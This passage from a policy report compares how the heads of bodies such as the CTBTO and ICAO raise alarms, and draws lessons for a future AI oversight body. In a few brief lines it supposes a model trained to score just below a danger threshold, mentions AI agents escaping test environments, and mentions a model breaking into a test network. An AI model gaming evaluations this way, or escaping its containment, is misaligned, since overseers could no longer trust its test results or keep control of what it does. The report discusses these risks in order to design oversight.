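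This caution did little harm. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), from a Norwegian institute with its own seismic station, called the explosion a nuclear test the same day, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions eight days later. But North Korea had boasted of the test, so governments did not need an international official to tell them what it was.

Zerbo was also much freer to take a political position than to state a technical conclusion. He had no right to make a formal finding, but he urged North Korea to stop testing and other governments to bring the treaty into force. Floyd has used the same freedom with larger powers. In April 2026 he warned publicly that if the United States, Russia or any other country tested a weapon, others would follow, and he said he had made the case against testing to Russia's foreign minister in Moscow.

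### The accusation against China

The method worked less well when the accused government denied the charge. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Floyd responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), saying that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

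Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement in rejecting the accusation, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2026). Then, on 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, he cited a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared network. He also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

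In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not show what had caused them.

Both of Floyd's statements can be true, since a signal too weak to identify is not "consistent with" a test in the technical sense. But a reader of the first would probably think the network had ruled out a Chinese test, while the second leaves the question open. If the network would usually miss a muffled explosion of a few hundred tonnes, its failure to identify one is little evidence that none took place. A head who is not allowed to judge still chooses which facts to put first, and Floyd could have mentioned the two small events in his first statement, before China quoted it.

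China and the United States had both relied on the same organisation, which is good evidence that they accepted its data as genuine, but this brought them no closer to agreement. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, pointed out that the CTBTO could not pursue the American claim without inspections or the treaty's procedures for questioning a government. Neither will be available until the treaty is in force, and China and the United States are among the states delaying that.

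### Thirty votes for an inspection

Only a member state will be able to request an inspection under the treaty. It must base the request on the network's data, technical information from its own satellites and instruments, or both. The Director-General will have six hours to pass the request to the accused government, which will then have 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour for the inspection to go ahead.

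Twenty-two members can therefore prevent an inspection by withholding their votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both sit on the Council, 20 are enough. Once the inspectors are at work, the test-ban treaty requires members to vote to stop the inspection, much as they must vote to block a challenge inspection of a suspected chemical weapons site.

| Decision | Votes needed | Result if the Council cannot agree |
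|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Stop it after the progress report, due within 25 days | 26 in favour of stopping | It continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 in favour | It ends on day 60 |
| Reject the inspectors' advice to end it early | 34 in favour of rejecting | It ends early |

The inspectors can thus end an inspection far more easily than they can start one. This suits a body whose staff are supposed to collect facts and then leave. It also makes sense for an AI inspection, because governments that hesitate to send inspectors into a data centre would have less reason to withdraw them once they had found something worth examining further.

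The Director-General will choose the inspectors and may send the Council any other information that seems relevant, but the Council will decide whether a breach occurred. Two smaller rules address complaints against other inspection bodies. The inspected government will see the draft report and have 48 hours to comment, and the Director-General must attach its comments. Iran had no such right when the nuclear agency assessed its past activities in 2025. Inspectors who disagree may also attach their observations, which might have prevented some of the controversy at the chemical weapons body over Douma.

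Nobody has tried these rules on a real case. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in autumn 2026. An exercise can show whether the equipment works, but not whether 30 governments would vote within four days to inspect a nuclear power.

### When the stations go silent

Automatic sharing fails if the state under suspicion can switch off the sensor. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Severodvinsk released radioactivity, and several Russian monitoring stations then stopped sending data. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Russian officials told the CTBTO the stations had "communication and network issues". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business.

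He had a point, since the treaty was not in force and the accident was not a nuclear test. Zerbo still announced on Twitter that two stations near the likely path of the plume had technical problems, and published a map of where it might have spread. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* described him as one of the first to link the loss of data from the stations to the explosion. Experts DW interviewed were convinced that Russia had cut the stations off deliberately.

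Zerbo's tweets filled a gap in the automatic system, but they depended on one official's willingness to annoy a nuclear power. The protocol already requires the treaty's data centre to report continuously on whether the stations are working. An AI treaty could go a little further and require a notice to every member whenever a required reading is more than, say, 24 hours late. All the members would then find out if the operator of an AI data centre unplugged a power meter.

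### Aviation's two leaders

ICAO divides the work of an executive head between two officials. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, provides for a Council of member states that elects a President for three years. The President convenes the Council and represents it but has no vote. The Council appoints a Secretary General, who runs the secretariat, and decides how that appointment can end. Because the President has the political platform and the Secretary General has the technical staff, it is harder for either to become as prominent as Rafael Grossi or Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. The split also leaves neither clearly responsible for raising an alarm.

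Article 54 of the Convention gives the Council the duty to report any breach to member states, and to tell the full Assembly if the state responsible does not correct it within a reasonable time. But the Council is made up of governments, which must first agree that a breach occurred, and the Convention sets no deadline for that.

The investigation of Ryanair flight FR4978 shows how this works. On 23 May 2021, the plane was crossing Belarus on its way from Athens to Vilnius when controllers passed on a bomb threat. It diverted to Minsk, where police arrested an opposition journalist, Roman Protasevich, and his girlfriend. The Council's President called an urgent meeting for 27 May, and the Council asked the secretariat to investigate. The secretariat assembled specialists in aviation security, aircraft operations, air navigation and law. They relied solely on information that countries supplied,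 according to ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation Report*.

The secretariat released its report to all 193 members on 17 January 2022 (ICAO, 2022). Two weeks later the Council praised the work but expressed concern at gaps in what Belarus had provided (ICAO, 2022). Representatives of Belarus took part in the discussion. The investigators then interviewed the Minsk controller who had handled the flight, obtained audio recordings, and updated the report.

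On 18 July 2022 the ICAO Council condemned Belarus for an act of unlawful interference (ICAO, 2022). According to Pozirk's *ICAO Council finds 2021 Ryanair flight diversion by Belarus unlawful*, the Council concluded that the threat was deliberately false and that the controllers had relayed it on the orders of senior Belarusian officials.

Because the secretariat gathered the facts and the Council made the judgment, Belarus could not easily dismiss the result as one official's opinion. But the judgment came almost fourteen months after the flight, while the European Union had closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks. Without a witness from the control room, the investigators would probably have had little evidence of who gave the orders. A similar inquiry into an AI incident would depend just as heavily on the company's cooperation, or on an employee willing to defy the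 company.

### Safety audits and published warnings

ICAO can act faster on ordinary safety problems, because states agreed in advance what its staff should look for. Since 1999 it has audited how governments supervise aviation, including how they license airlines and crews and investigate accidents. The auditors work through standard questions, and if they find that a government is letting an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum international standards, creating an immediate risk, the secretariat can issue a "significant safety concern". The government first gets a chance to answer or fix the problem. If it does neither, ICAO warns the other members, and eventually the public.

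Such a notice led other states to restrict Thai airlines in 2015. Auditors had found serious faults in how Thailand's government certified airlines. In March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding charter flights, before ICAO put a red flag against Thailand on its public website in June. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, after Thailand had re-examined its airlines.

The secretariat had in effect made a formal finding, which other governments then enforced. ICAO had not ordered anyone to ground a plane, and the Council had not voted on the notice. Thailand could end the damage by correcting the faults, which gave it a better reason to cooperate than a condemnation would have. The published standard also made it hard to portray the notice as a personal attack by the Secretary General.

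### Whether open data can replace a strong head

The case for relying on shared data is that governments gain little by pressuring the head. American sanctions on judges and prosecutors can slow the International Criminal Court's work, but punishing Floyd would not keep a seismic reading from the other members. Russia's conduct gives this some support. It revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 but completed its share of the network that December, and it was still sending data from its stations in 2026. Iran, by contrast, stopped cooperating with an agency whose reports could lead to a finding against it.

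However, the comparison is too favorable to the CTBTO, because it asks less of governments than the nuclear agency does and foreign air forces have not bombed Russia's nuclear sites. Russia also stopped sending some of its data in 2019, when the readings might have embarrassed it. Governments seem to keep sharing data mainly when doing so does them little harm.

Critics can fairly reply that governments find it easy to ignore data that comes without a conclusion. Most lack the specialists to interpret a faint seismic signal, so they tend to believe whichever large power they already trust. A bolder Executive Secretary could not have honestly settled the dispute over China, which looks like an example of this problem, because the evidence was too weak. The organisation needed the power to inspect, which it did not have in 2020, when inspectors might still have found fresh traces. The CTBTO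 has not yet faced the harder test of having strong evidence against a powerful government that denies everything.

ICAO's safety notices suggest a way to reach a conclusion without giving the head much discretion. Members of an AI body could agree on a set of tests and a danger level for each, and require the secretariat to notify everyone within a day when a model exceeded one. The head could not suppress a notice to please a government or issue one on a hunch. Who ran the tests would matter a great deal, because a company that ran its own could train a model to score just below the danger level.

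AI data would also be harder to share than seismic data. A full record of how a model broke into a test network could help a criminal do the same, and it would include trade secrets. The secretariat could send every member the score and the name of the test but let only cleared experts from several countries see the details. Members would then have to take more on trust than they do with seismic data. Fixed danger levels would also miss any hazard nobody had thought to test for, so the head would still need a right to warn of such hazards.

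## What studies of many organisations find about their heads

The histories of individual heads suggest that a veto over appointments, or the hope of a second term, makes a head more cautious. But each case has other possible explanations, such as the head's temperament or relations between the great powers. Researchers have therefore compared many organisations to see which patterns recur. They have learned a good deal about the rules heads work under, but much less about how those rules affect what heads do.

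### From Cox to the study of delegation

Research on the subject usually starts from Robert Cox's *The Executive Head* (1969). Cox suggested that the quality of a head's leadership might matter most in determining how far an international organisation's authority grew. According to Wouters and Odermatt's *Individual Leadership in Guiding Change in Global Governance Institutions* (2016), he thought a head needed the skill to stay in control of the bureaucracy and a clear view of the conflicts and alliances among governments. Cox drew heavily on the International Labour Organization, especially under its energetic first director, Albert Thomas. He called the essay a preliminary effort, and it illustrated a theory but did not test it.

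Thirty years later Andrew Moravcsik, who studied European integration, concluded that heads could not exert independent influence. Neither view explained why some heads had more room to act independently than others. Darren Hawkins and colleagues took up that question in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006) and distinguished the discretion that states grant on purpose from the room that remains once the states' controls are in place. That room tends to grow when members disagree, because they also cannot agree on how to control the head.

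Governments watch an agent in two ways. They can demand regular reports and audits, which this literature calls police patrols, or wait for somebody to complain, which it calls fire alarms. Canada complained about the SARS travel advice, for example, and Iran about the nuclear agency's 2025 report. Waiting for complaints takes little effort, but a false warning from the agent draws complaints far more readily than a late one, as WHO's emergencies showed. Members who rely on complaints will therefore tend to punish a head who acts rashly and overlook one who is too timid.

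Officials also influence the controls themselves. Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) found that staff of existing organisations often help to design new ones, and that governments tend to have weaker control over the bodies these officials helped to design. The link may not be causal, since governments that already want an independent body may be more willing to let officials draft its rules. Still, if UN staff write the first draft of an AI treaty, governments have reason to check closely how much control it gives them.

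In *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, Hall and Woods (2018) sorted the constraints on heads into legal and political rules, shortages of money and staff, and the habits of the bureaucracy. They also explained that a head's effect is hard to measure because heads differ greatly in their powers and circumstances, and because an outcome that looks like a leader's achievement may have other causes.

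Two kinds of selection make the problem worse. Scholars have mostly written about exceptional heads, such as Dag Hammarskjöld at the UN, Robert McNamara at the World Bank and Gro Harlem Brundtland at WHO, so the case studies include few ordinary ones. Governments may also prefer candidates without bold ideas, so a head who keeps quiet may be responding to pressure, or may have been chosen because governments expected them to.

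### Counting a head's powers

In *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations*, Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2022) present the first dataset devoted to executive heads, which covers 128 of them in 18 organisations from 1980 to 2015. To build it, they read each organisation's founding texts and gave the head one point for each of eight powers: proposing items for decision, brokering agreements, monitoring members' compliance, taking part in settling disputes, proposing the whole budget, appointing staff, representing the organisation and using a research department.

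They then sorted the organisations by the share of members that were democracies. The averages below come from the scores they gave each organisation.

| Share of democracies | Organisations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 per cent or less | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, Arab Maghreb Union, Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, ASEAN | 1.3 |
| Over 24 and up to 60 per cent | Nine, including the UN, the African Union and the Commonwealth | 2.8 |
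| Over 60 per cent | European Union, OECD, Nordic Council, OSCE, Council of Europe | 3.6 |

Takahashi and colleagues suggest that autocratic governments fear an independent head might put their repression on the agenda. That is plausible, but the table compares only four organisations with five. The five are mostly European organisations of rich countries, which may delegate more for other reasons. A single organisation can also shift an average a long way. Without the UN, which scores 8, the middle group's average falls to 2.2.

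The index measures what a head may do while serving, but not how easily a government can block the head from staying in office. The UN Secretary-General has a perfect score and ranks as the most powerful of the 18 heads, even though any of five governments can veto a second term.

A head can also have more influence than the office's formal powers provide. In May 2008 a cyclone devastated Myanmar, whose military rulers distrusted foreign aid workers. Surin Pitsuwan, the secretary-general of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, had no formal authority over disaster relief, but he led the association's aid effort and acted as a link to the outside world. ASEAN's new charter, which raised the office's score from 1 to 6, came into force only that December. Surin was the first former foreign minister to hold the post, having served in that role in Thailand, and ministers found it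 hard to ignore him. This is one case, and the aid effort still needed Myanmar's consent.

The average score across the 18 organisations rose from 1980 until about 2007 and then levelled off just below 4. The dataset leaves out single-purpose bodies such as WHO and the nuclear agency, because governments seem to delegate more readily on technical matters than on security. An AI oversight body would deal with both, so the averages are a poor guide to how much power its members would accept.

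The same team extended the data to 2020. The published version, *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations* (Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa, 2025), also examined how heads' characteristics relate to an organisation's adoption of liberal norms. That comes closer to measuring influence, but adopting a norm is very different from accusing a member.

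Other researchers have measured the whole secretariat rather than just its head. Bauer and Ege (2016) built an index of a secretariat's capacity for independent action from features of its administrative structure, and Bauer, Ege and Wagner collected such data for 20 organisations. Both measure how far a secretariat could act independently, for example because it has its own researchers and a secure budget, but not whether it did. *Means of bureaucratic influence* (2024) describes the degree and conditions of bureaucratic influence as still vigorously debated.

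### Selection by a few governments

More open selection has not necessarily changed who decides. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published full terms of appointment for its managing director, and its board interviewed the candidates. The post still went to a European under an informal convention, according to the World Economic Forum's *Effective Leadership in International Organizations* (2015). Ngaire Woods led the project behind that report and Nina Hall was on the research team, so the report is not independent of their later article. The team compared 11 organisations, mostly development banks and UN agencies, and did not claim that they were representative.

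*Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations* (Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey, 2009), a report by three inspectors from the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, also recorded allegations that candidates or their governments had offered delegates gifts and trips, and had promised jobs, contracts or donations in return for votes. The inspectors interviewed officials at 26 organisations but did not say how common the practice was. In the 2026 race for Secretary-General, candidates must disclose how they finance their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, which can reveal who paid for their flights but not what they promised in private.

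The clearest example of one government overriding the rest is still the United States' veto of a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996, when the other fourteen members of the Security Council voted for him. Nobody has shown statistically that heads chosen under a veto warn less often than others. The UN is the only organisation in its system where a single government can veto the choice of head, so researchers have only nine Secretaries-General to study and no good comparison group.

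### Earmarked money

Governments fund international organisations partly through fixed dues, which the organisation can spend on its agreed programme, and partly through voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark for a particular project or country. In 2012 voluntary contributions made up 76 per cent of WHO's funds and 98 per cent of the UN refugee agency's, according to the World Economic Forum. At the International Organization for Migration, more than 97 per cent of the money came from outside the core budget.

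The head of an organisation that depends on earmarked gifts can shift little money without asking a donor. The organisation also has good reason to avoid offending its largest donors. Their control is less visible than a veto, because a donor can decline to renew a grant without a board vote. But earmarked money can also give a head more freedom, because a donor may pay at once for something new that the full membership would argue about for years.

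These figures measure how much the organisations depend on donors, but not what donors get in return. WHO's recent cuts showed that a head who is short of money can still declare an emergency but has fewer staff to detect one. Donors to an AI body might pay generously for tests of rivals' models, or of dangers they already worry about, and leave the head with no money for other tests. Fixed dues should therefore cover at least the testing and investigation needed to raise an alarm.

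### Control of senior posts

Eight of the 18 organisations in the Takahashi dataset let their head appoint the staff throughout the period, and seven never did. Even where heads have this power, governments press them to hire particular people for senior posts, and the choice of head affects hiring at lower levels.

Records of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 show that when a country's national held an agency's top post or a deputy's post, the number of professional staff from that country grew about 4 per cent a year faster than it otherwise would have. A country with 100 professionals in an agency would gain roughly 20 more over five years. There was no clear effect on clerical and support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally.

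This is stronger evidence than most in the field, because it follows the same country in the same agency over time. Staff numbers were not already rising unusually fast before the appointment. But it is not an experiment, and a government that becomes more interested in an agency might campaign for its leadership and encourage its citizens to apply in the same years. Countries also gave more voluntary money to agencies that their nationals led, and larger contributions were associated with more staff. The effect looked larger in agencies that relied more on voluntary contributions, but the difference could have been due to chance.

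An agency can have more staff from one country without favouring that country. In an AI body, the danger depends on which posts they hold. A government whose nationals run the testing division could hear of an alarm before the head sends it, or discourage one by disputing the results internally. The members could require the head, the deputies and the chief of testing to come from different countries, much as the International Criminal Court does for its prosecutor and deputies. A newly elected head will also find it easier to refuse jobs to the governments that backed them if an independent panel must first shortlist the applicants.

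### Audit, ethics and appraisal

In 2009 many UN organisations had stricter conduct rules for ordinary staff than for their heads. Zahran and colleagues found that some organisations' staff rules applied to the head only in part or not at all. Several did not ban the head from paid outside work or restrict the jobs a former head could take. Eight, including WHO and the nuclear agency, had no policy requiring the head to disclose personal finances. Organisations often had no procedure for handling misconduct accusations against the head, because the head made the final decision on such cases.

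The inspectors recommended that investigators report directly to the member states when the accused is the head. By 2015 all 11 organisations in the World Economic Forum comparison had an ethics code covering their heads, but some kept the code private and not all enforced it. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had a compliance officer who reported to its president, which is a problem if a complaint is about the president. The evaluation offices of the IMF, the World Bank and the European bank, which judge whether programmes work, reported to the boards.

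Neither comparison tested whether such rules improve a head's conduct, and counting scandals could not settle it, because an organisation with a good ethics office may uncover more misconduct than one without, and so look worse. The case for outside investigators is therefore mainly logical, since people should not investigate their own boss and then report to that boss. An AI body would need to bar its head and senior staff from holding shares in AI companies, and make them wait some years before working for one, though the older organisations could treat such a rule as optional.

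The 2015 comparison found no organisation with a published procedure for setting its head's performance goals, whereas 96 per cent of the largest American companies evaluated their chief executives every year. The IMF's board began annual appraisals of the managing director in 2009 and can raise the director's pay for merit. At WHO, Margaret Chan wrote an assessment of her own first term when she sought a second in 2012.

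An annual appraisal by the board is sensible for the head of a development bank. But when a head may have to report on board members, an appraisal gives the board another way to pressure the head, particularly if pay depends on it. The members could ask outside reviewers to examine how the head weighed the evidence in past decisions, including decisions not to warn, without tying salary to the results. Routine reviews of this kind would also help detect timidity, which complaints rarely expose.

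### One term or two

Most heads of organisations in the UN system serve a term of four or five years and can serve a second. In 2009, the inspectors wanted every organisation to limit its head to two terms of no more than five years each, to spread the posts among regions, improve the balance of men and women, and bring in new ideas. They noted that some governments preferred a single term.

The argument for a single term is about independence. Suppose a head values each year of a second five-year term equally, and expects an unwelcome warning to cut the chance of getting that term from 80 to 50 per cent. The warning then costs the head the equivalent of

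(0.8 − 0.5) × 5 = 1.5 years in office.

Limiting the head to a single term removes this drawback and also the problem of a head who campaigns for re-election while in office. The International Telecommunication Union puts staff members on unpaid leave when they run for its elected posts, but the inspectors recognised that an organisation can hardly suspend its head for months whenever the head seeks re-election.

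Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, two former UN officials, proposed a single seven-year term in 1996 for the Secretary-General and the heads of UN agencies. The panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf proposed the same for WHO in 2021. Ban Ki-moon, who served two terms as Secretary-General, revived the idea in December 2025, when he told the Security Council that the present system left the office "overly dependent" on the permanent members. *Is the UN Ready for a Non-Renewable 7-Year Term for the Secretary-General?* (Deen, 2025) reports the view of Anwarul Chowdhury, a former under-secretary-general, that Secretaries-General take on obligations to the permanent members in their first term and fulfil them in their second. If Chowdhury is right, heads also face pressure in a second term, and a single-term head could still owe favours from the first election.

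Arab News' *UN chief contender proposes single term to break deadlock* reported that Ivonne Baki, who proposed a single five-year term in the 2026 race for Secretary-General, argued that this was enough time to reform the UN. She made the offer on the day she came last in the tenth straw poll. A candidate's promise would also be weaker protection than a rule, because a popular Secretary-General could later agree to stay.

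Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN's treaty section, objected that the organisation would have to keep a poor leader for seven years, and that it can already keep a good one for ten.

| Rule | A poor head leaves after | A good head leaves after | Years spent hoping for reappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two five-year terms | 5 years | 10 years | Up to 5 |
| One seven-year term | 7 years | 7 years | None |
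| One five-year term | 5 years | 5 years | None |

The first row is based on the assumption that governments reappoint good heads and drop poor ones. The veto of Boutros-Ghali's second term and the General Assembly's habit of reappointing most Secretaries-General are both evidence against it.

A second objection is that a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to work hard or listen. The best evidence comes from American state governors. The *Report on Term-Limits Part II* describes research comparing governors who had spent equal time in office, only some of whom could run again. Those who could run again performed better, which suggests that the prospect of an election made them try harder. Among governors with the same right to run again, those in later terms also did better, probably because voters had removed weaker ones. Limiting the head to a single term would give up both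 benefits.

But governors answer to voters, who mostly want the same things from them as the public does. The head of an oversight body would answer to the governments it inspects, and a head who worked harder to please them could write softer reports. The finding about governors therefore supports the objection when the head is managing staff and money, but much less when the head is issuing warnings. Publishing outside reviews of the head's decisions could keep some of the benefit of a possible second term, because the head would still have a reputation to protect.

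The evidence on heads themselves comes from a handful of cases, and those at WHO conflict. A single term also does not remove other pressures, such as the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutors or a head's hopes of a different job. The case for a single term is good, but it rests on reasoning about incentives and the testimony of insiders. Nobody has measured how a single term affects warnings.

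People disagree even about how the UN could make the change. Chowdhury believes it would require amending the Charter, which needs the permanent members' consent. Urquhart and Childers thought a General Assembly resolution would be enough, and they seem to be right about the length of the term, because the Charter does not mention it. A new AI treaty could settle the matter in one sentence, before any sitting head or government had a stake in the answer.

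## The AI bodies that exist in 2026 and what their leaders may do

The United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, 38 governments have signed an agreement for a new organisation in Shanghai, and the European Union lets independent experts warn its regulator about a dangerous model. None of these bodies is yet known to have an executive head with powers like those at the nuclear agency or WHO. The nearest equivalents chair a meeting, write a report or send an alert.

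### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so a member who works for a government or a company does not represent that employer on the panel.

The Secretary-General has most of the influence over who sits on the panel. He invites applications under published criteria and recommends all 40 members, whom the Assembly then appoints. António Guterres chose the first members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed the applications, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated,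 and members must keep doing so throughout their term.

The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution creating the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, whose representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. This complaint has some merit, because the resolution does not require the Secretary-General to explain why these 40 people were chosen over the other candidates.

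Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but thought one expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, because it said the expert managed a leading state bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one name. This stops governments from blocking individual experts they dislike, but it also stops them from rejecting one for a good reason.

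No state could veto the list of panel members. But the members' terms end in February 2029, and the next list will come from a Secretary-General whose appointment any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed. A permanent member that dislikes the panel still has an indirect way to influence it.

The panel's task is to assess "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. It must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It could report how often AI agents have escaped from test environments, for example, but not tell governments to ban the agents. Nothing in the resolution lets governments approve or block the text. They have more control over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.

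The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, which gives them a regular chance to report dangers. But they cannot call a meeting, demand a company's records or make a formal finding. The resolution does not say whether a co-chair may issue a warning without the rest of the panel's agreement.

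Britain's representative asked the new members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The dispute over Douma at the chemical weapons body suggests this was good advice. A panel of 40 can easily obscure a minority's warning by choosing wording that everyone can accept.

### Can the panel choose its own subjects?

The resolution allows the panel to include "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read on its own, this phrase lets the scientists choose the subject and timing of a brief without a request from a government or the Secretary-General. This discretion is modest but probably the most useful the panel has.

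The sentence can also be read more narrowly, to mean that the briefs are only parts of the annual report. The panel must present that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN conference that first met in July 2026. The panel published its thematic brief in September, which supports the broader reading that it can publish when it sees a need, without waiting for the next conference.

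The brief is weaker evidence that the panel can choose any subject it likes. A government or the Secretary-General could have suggested the topic, and this is a single publication that no powerful member resisted. A better test would be a brief on one company's model, or on a danger that a permanent member of the Security Council preferred not to discuss. Even then, the panel would be working from existing research, which usually appears months after the events it describes.

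The resolution contains no procedure for removing a member or a co-chair. Governments can still change the panel, because the Assembly may decide on its future during the session that opens in September 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end. Funding also constrains the panel, which gets its staff support from within the UN's existing resources. The resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The UN must make these contributions public, so outsiders can at least see whether an AI company is helping to pay for an assessment of AI.

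### The Global Dialogue's chairs

The Dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together for up to two days a year. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session.

The co-chairs identify the main topics and write a summary of the discussion. This gives them some power over the agenda, but they cannot call an extra session if something goes wrong in October. The next session is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will also consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. They could use those talks to propose a system for reporting incidents, but the governments would have to agree to it.

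### The Shanghai organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The 29 included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards, lists 37 signatories, without the United States or Australia. A thirty-eighth country signed later.

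Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed each article of the agreement. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Members are to share technology, train people, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and coordinate their rules and technical standards. One stated purpose is to address AI risks together, but Magliveras describes no power to inspect laboratories, investigate incidents or warn governments.

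The agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council of member states, which makes the decisions. Magliveras does not mention a head of the Secretariat. SESEC describes the Secretariat only as carrying out the Council's decisions, and reported in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership. It is therefore unclear from the published accounts who will appoint the head, for how long, and who could dismiss them.

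The Council's members elect its Chairperson at their annual meeting "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not set out the Chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so. Those rules could matter a good deal, since they could let the Chairperson call an urgent meeting or leave that to the members.

The Council decides by consensus. If members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. Two thirds of all members must be present. The table shows the smallest number of votes that could pass a decision if everyone present voted for or against.

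| Members | Must be present | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. These are right only if one of the members present abstains and the Council ignores abstentions, as the chemical weapons body's Conference does. His broader point still holds, because fewer than half of the members could pass a decision at a poorly attended meeting.

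Under this approval rule, poor attendance could defeat a proposal to warn about a model. Somebody must also decide when to stop seeking consensus. If the rules of procedure give that decision to the Chairperson, a Chairperson who wanted to protect a government could keep the talks going.

The agreement takes effect after only three states have ratified it. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that a Chinese spokesman said China was the first country to ratify. The Russian news agency Tatar-inform reported that Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree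 and mentions no third ratification, so it may have confused the decree's date with the agreement's.

An early start would let two or three governments write the rules that later members inherit, including the rules that govern the organisation's head. La Verità reported that the Chinese spokesman also said China would manage the organisation's operations in the meantime. Host governments often do this for new organisations, but the first head may find staff and working habits already in place, and will need the host's goodwill for visas and buildings.

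The new body's membership is another reason to expect a cautious head. Takahashi and colleagues found that heads have had the fewest formal powers in organisations with few democracies, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The prediction is only a weak one, because the new body's signatories include some large democracies.

Its budget could make the head more or less independent. Members pay dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund a body that might later have to criticise it. An oversight body with inspectors should refuse such money, because a majority of governments may want a large gift as much as the Secretariat does.

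Magliveras thinks the organisation matters more because the UN's own AI bodies cannot make binding rules. The organisation's Council could, for instance, require members to report serious incidents to the Secretariat. That would give the head a real source of information about Chinese models, which no existing international body has. The rule would not cover American laboratories unless the United States joined.

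### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act, which binds companies selling AI in 27 countries, contains the clearest power to raise alerts yet written for AI. Article 90 lets a panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

The Commission, the EU's executive, selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI companies, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. They can send an alert if they have "reason to suspect" that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". They must therefore identify a specific danger, but they don't have to prove it and can send the alert before anyone has been hurt.

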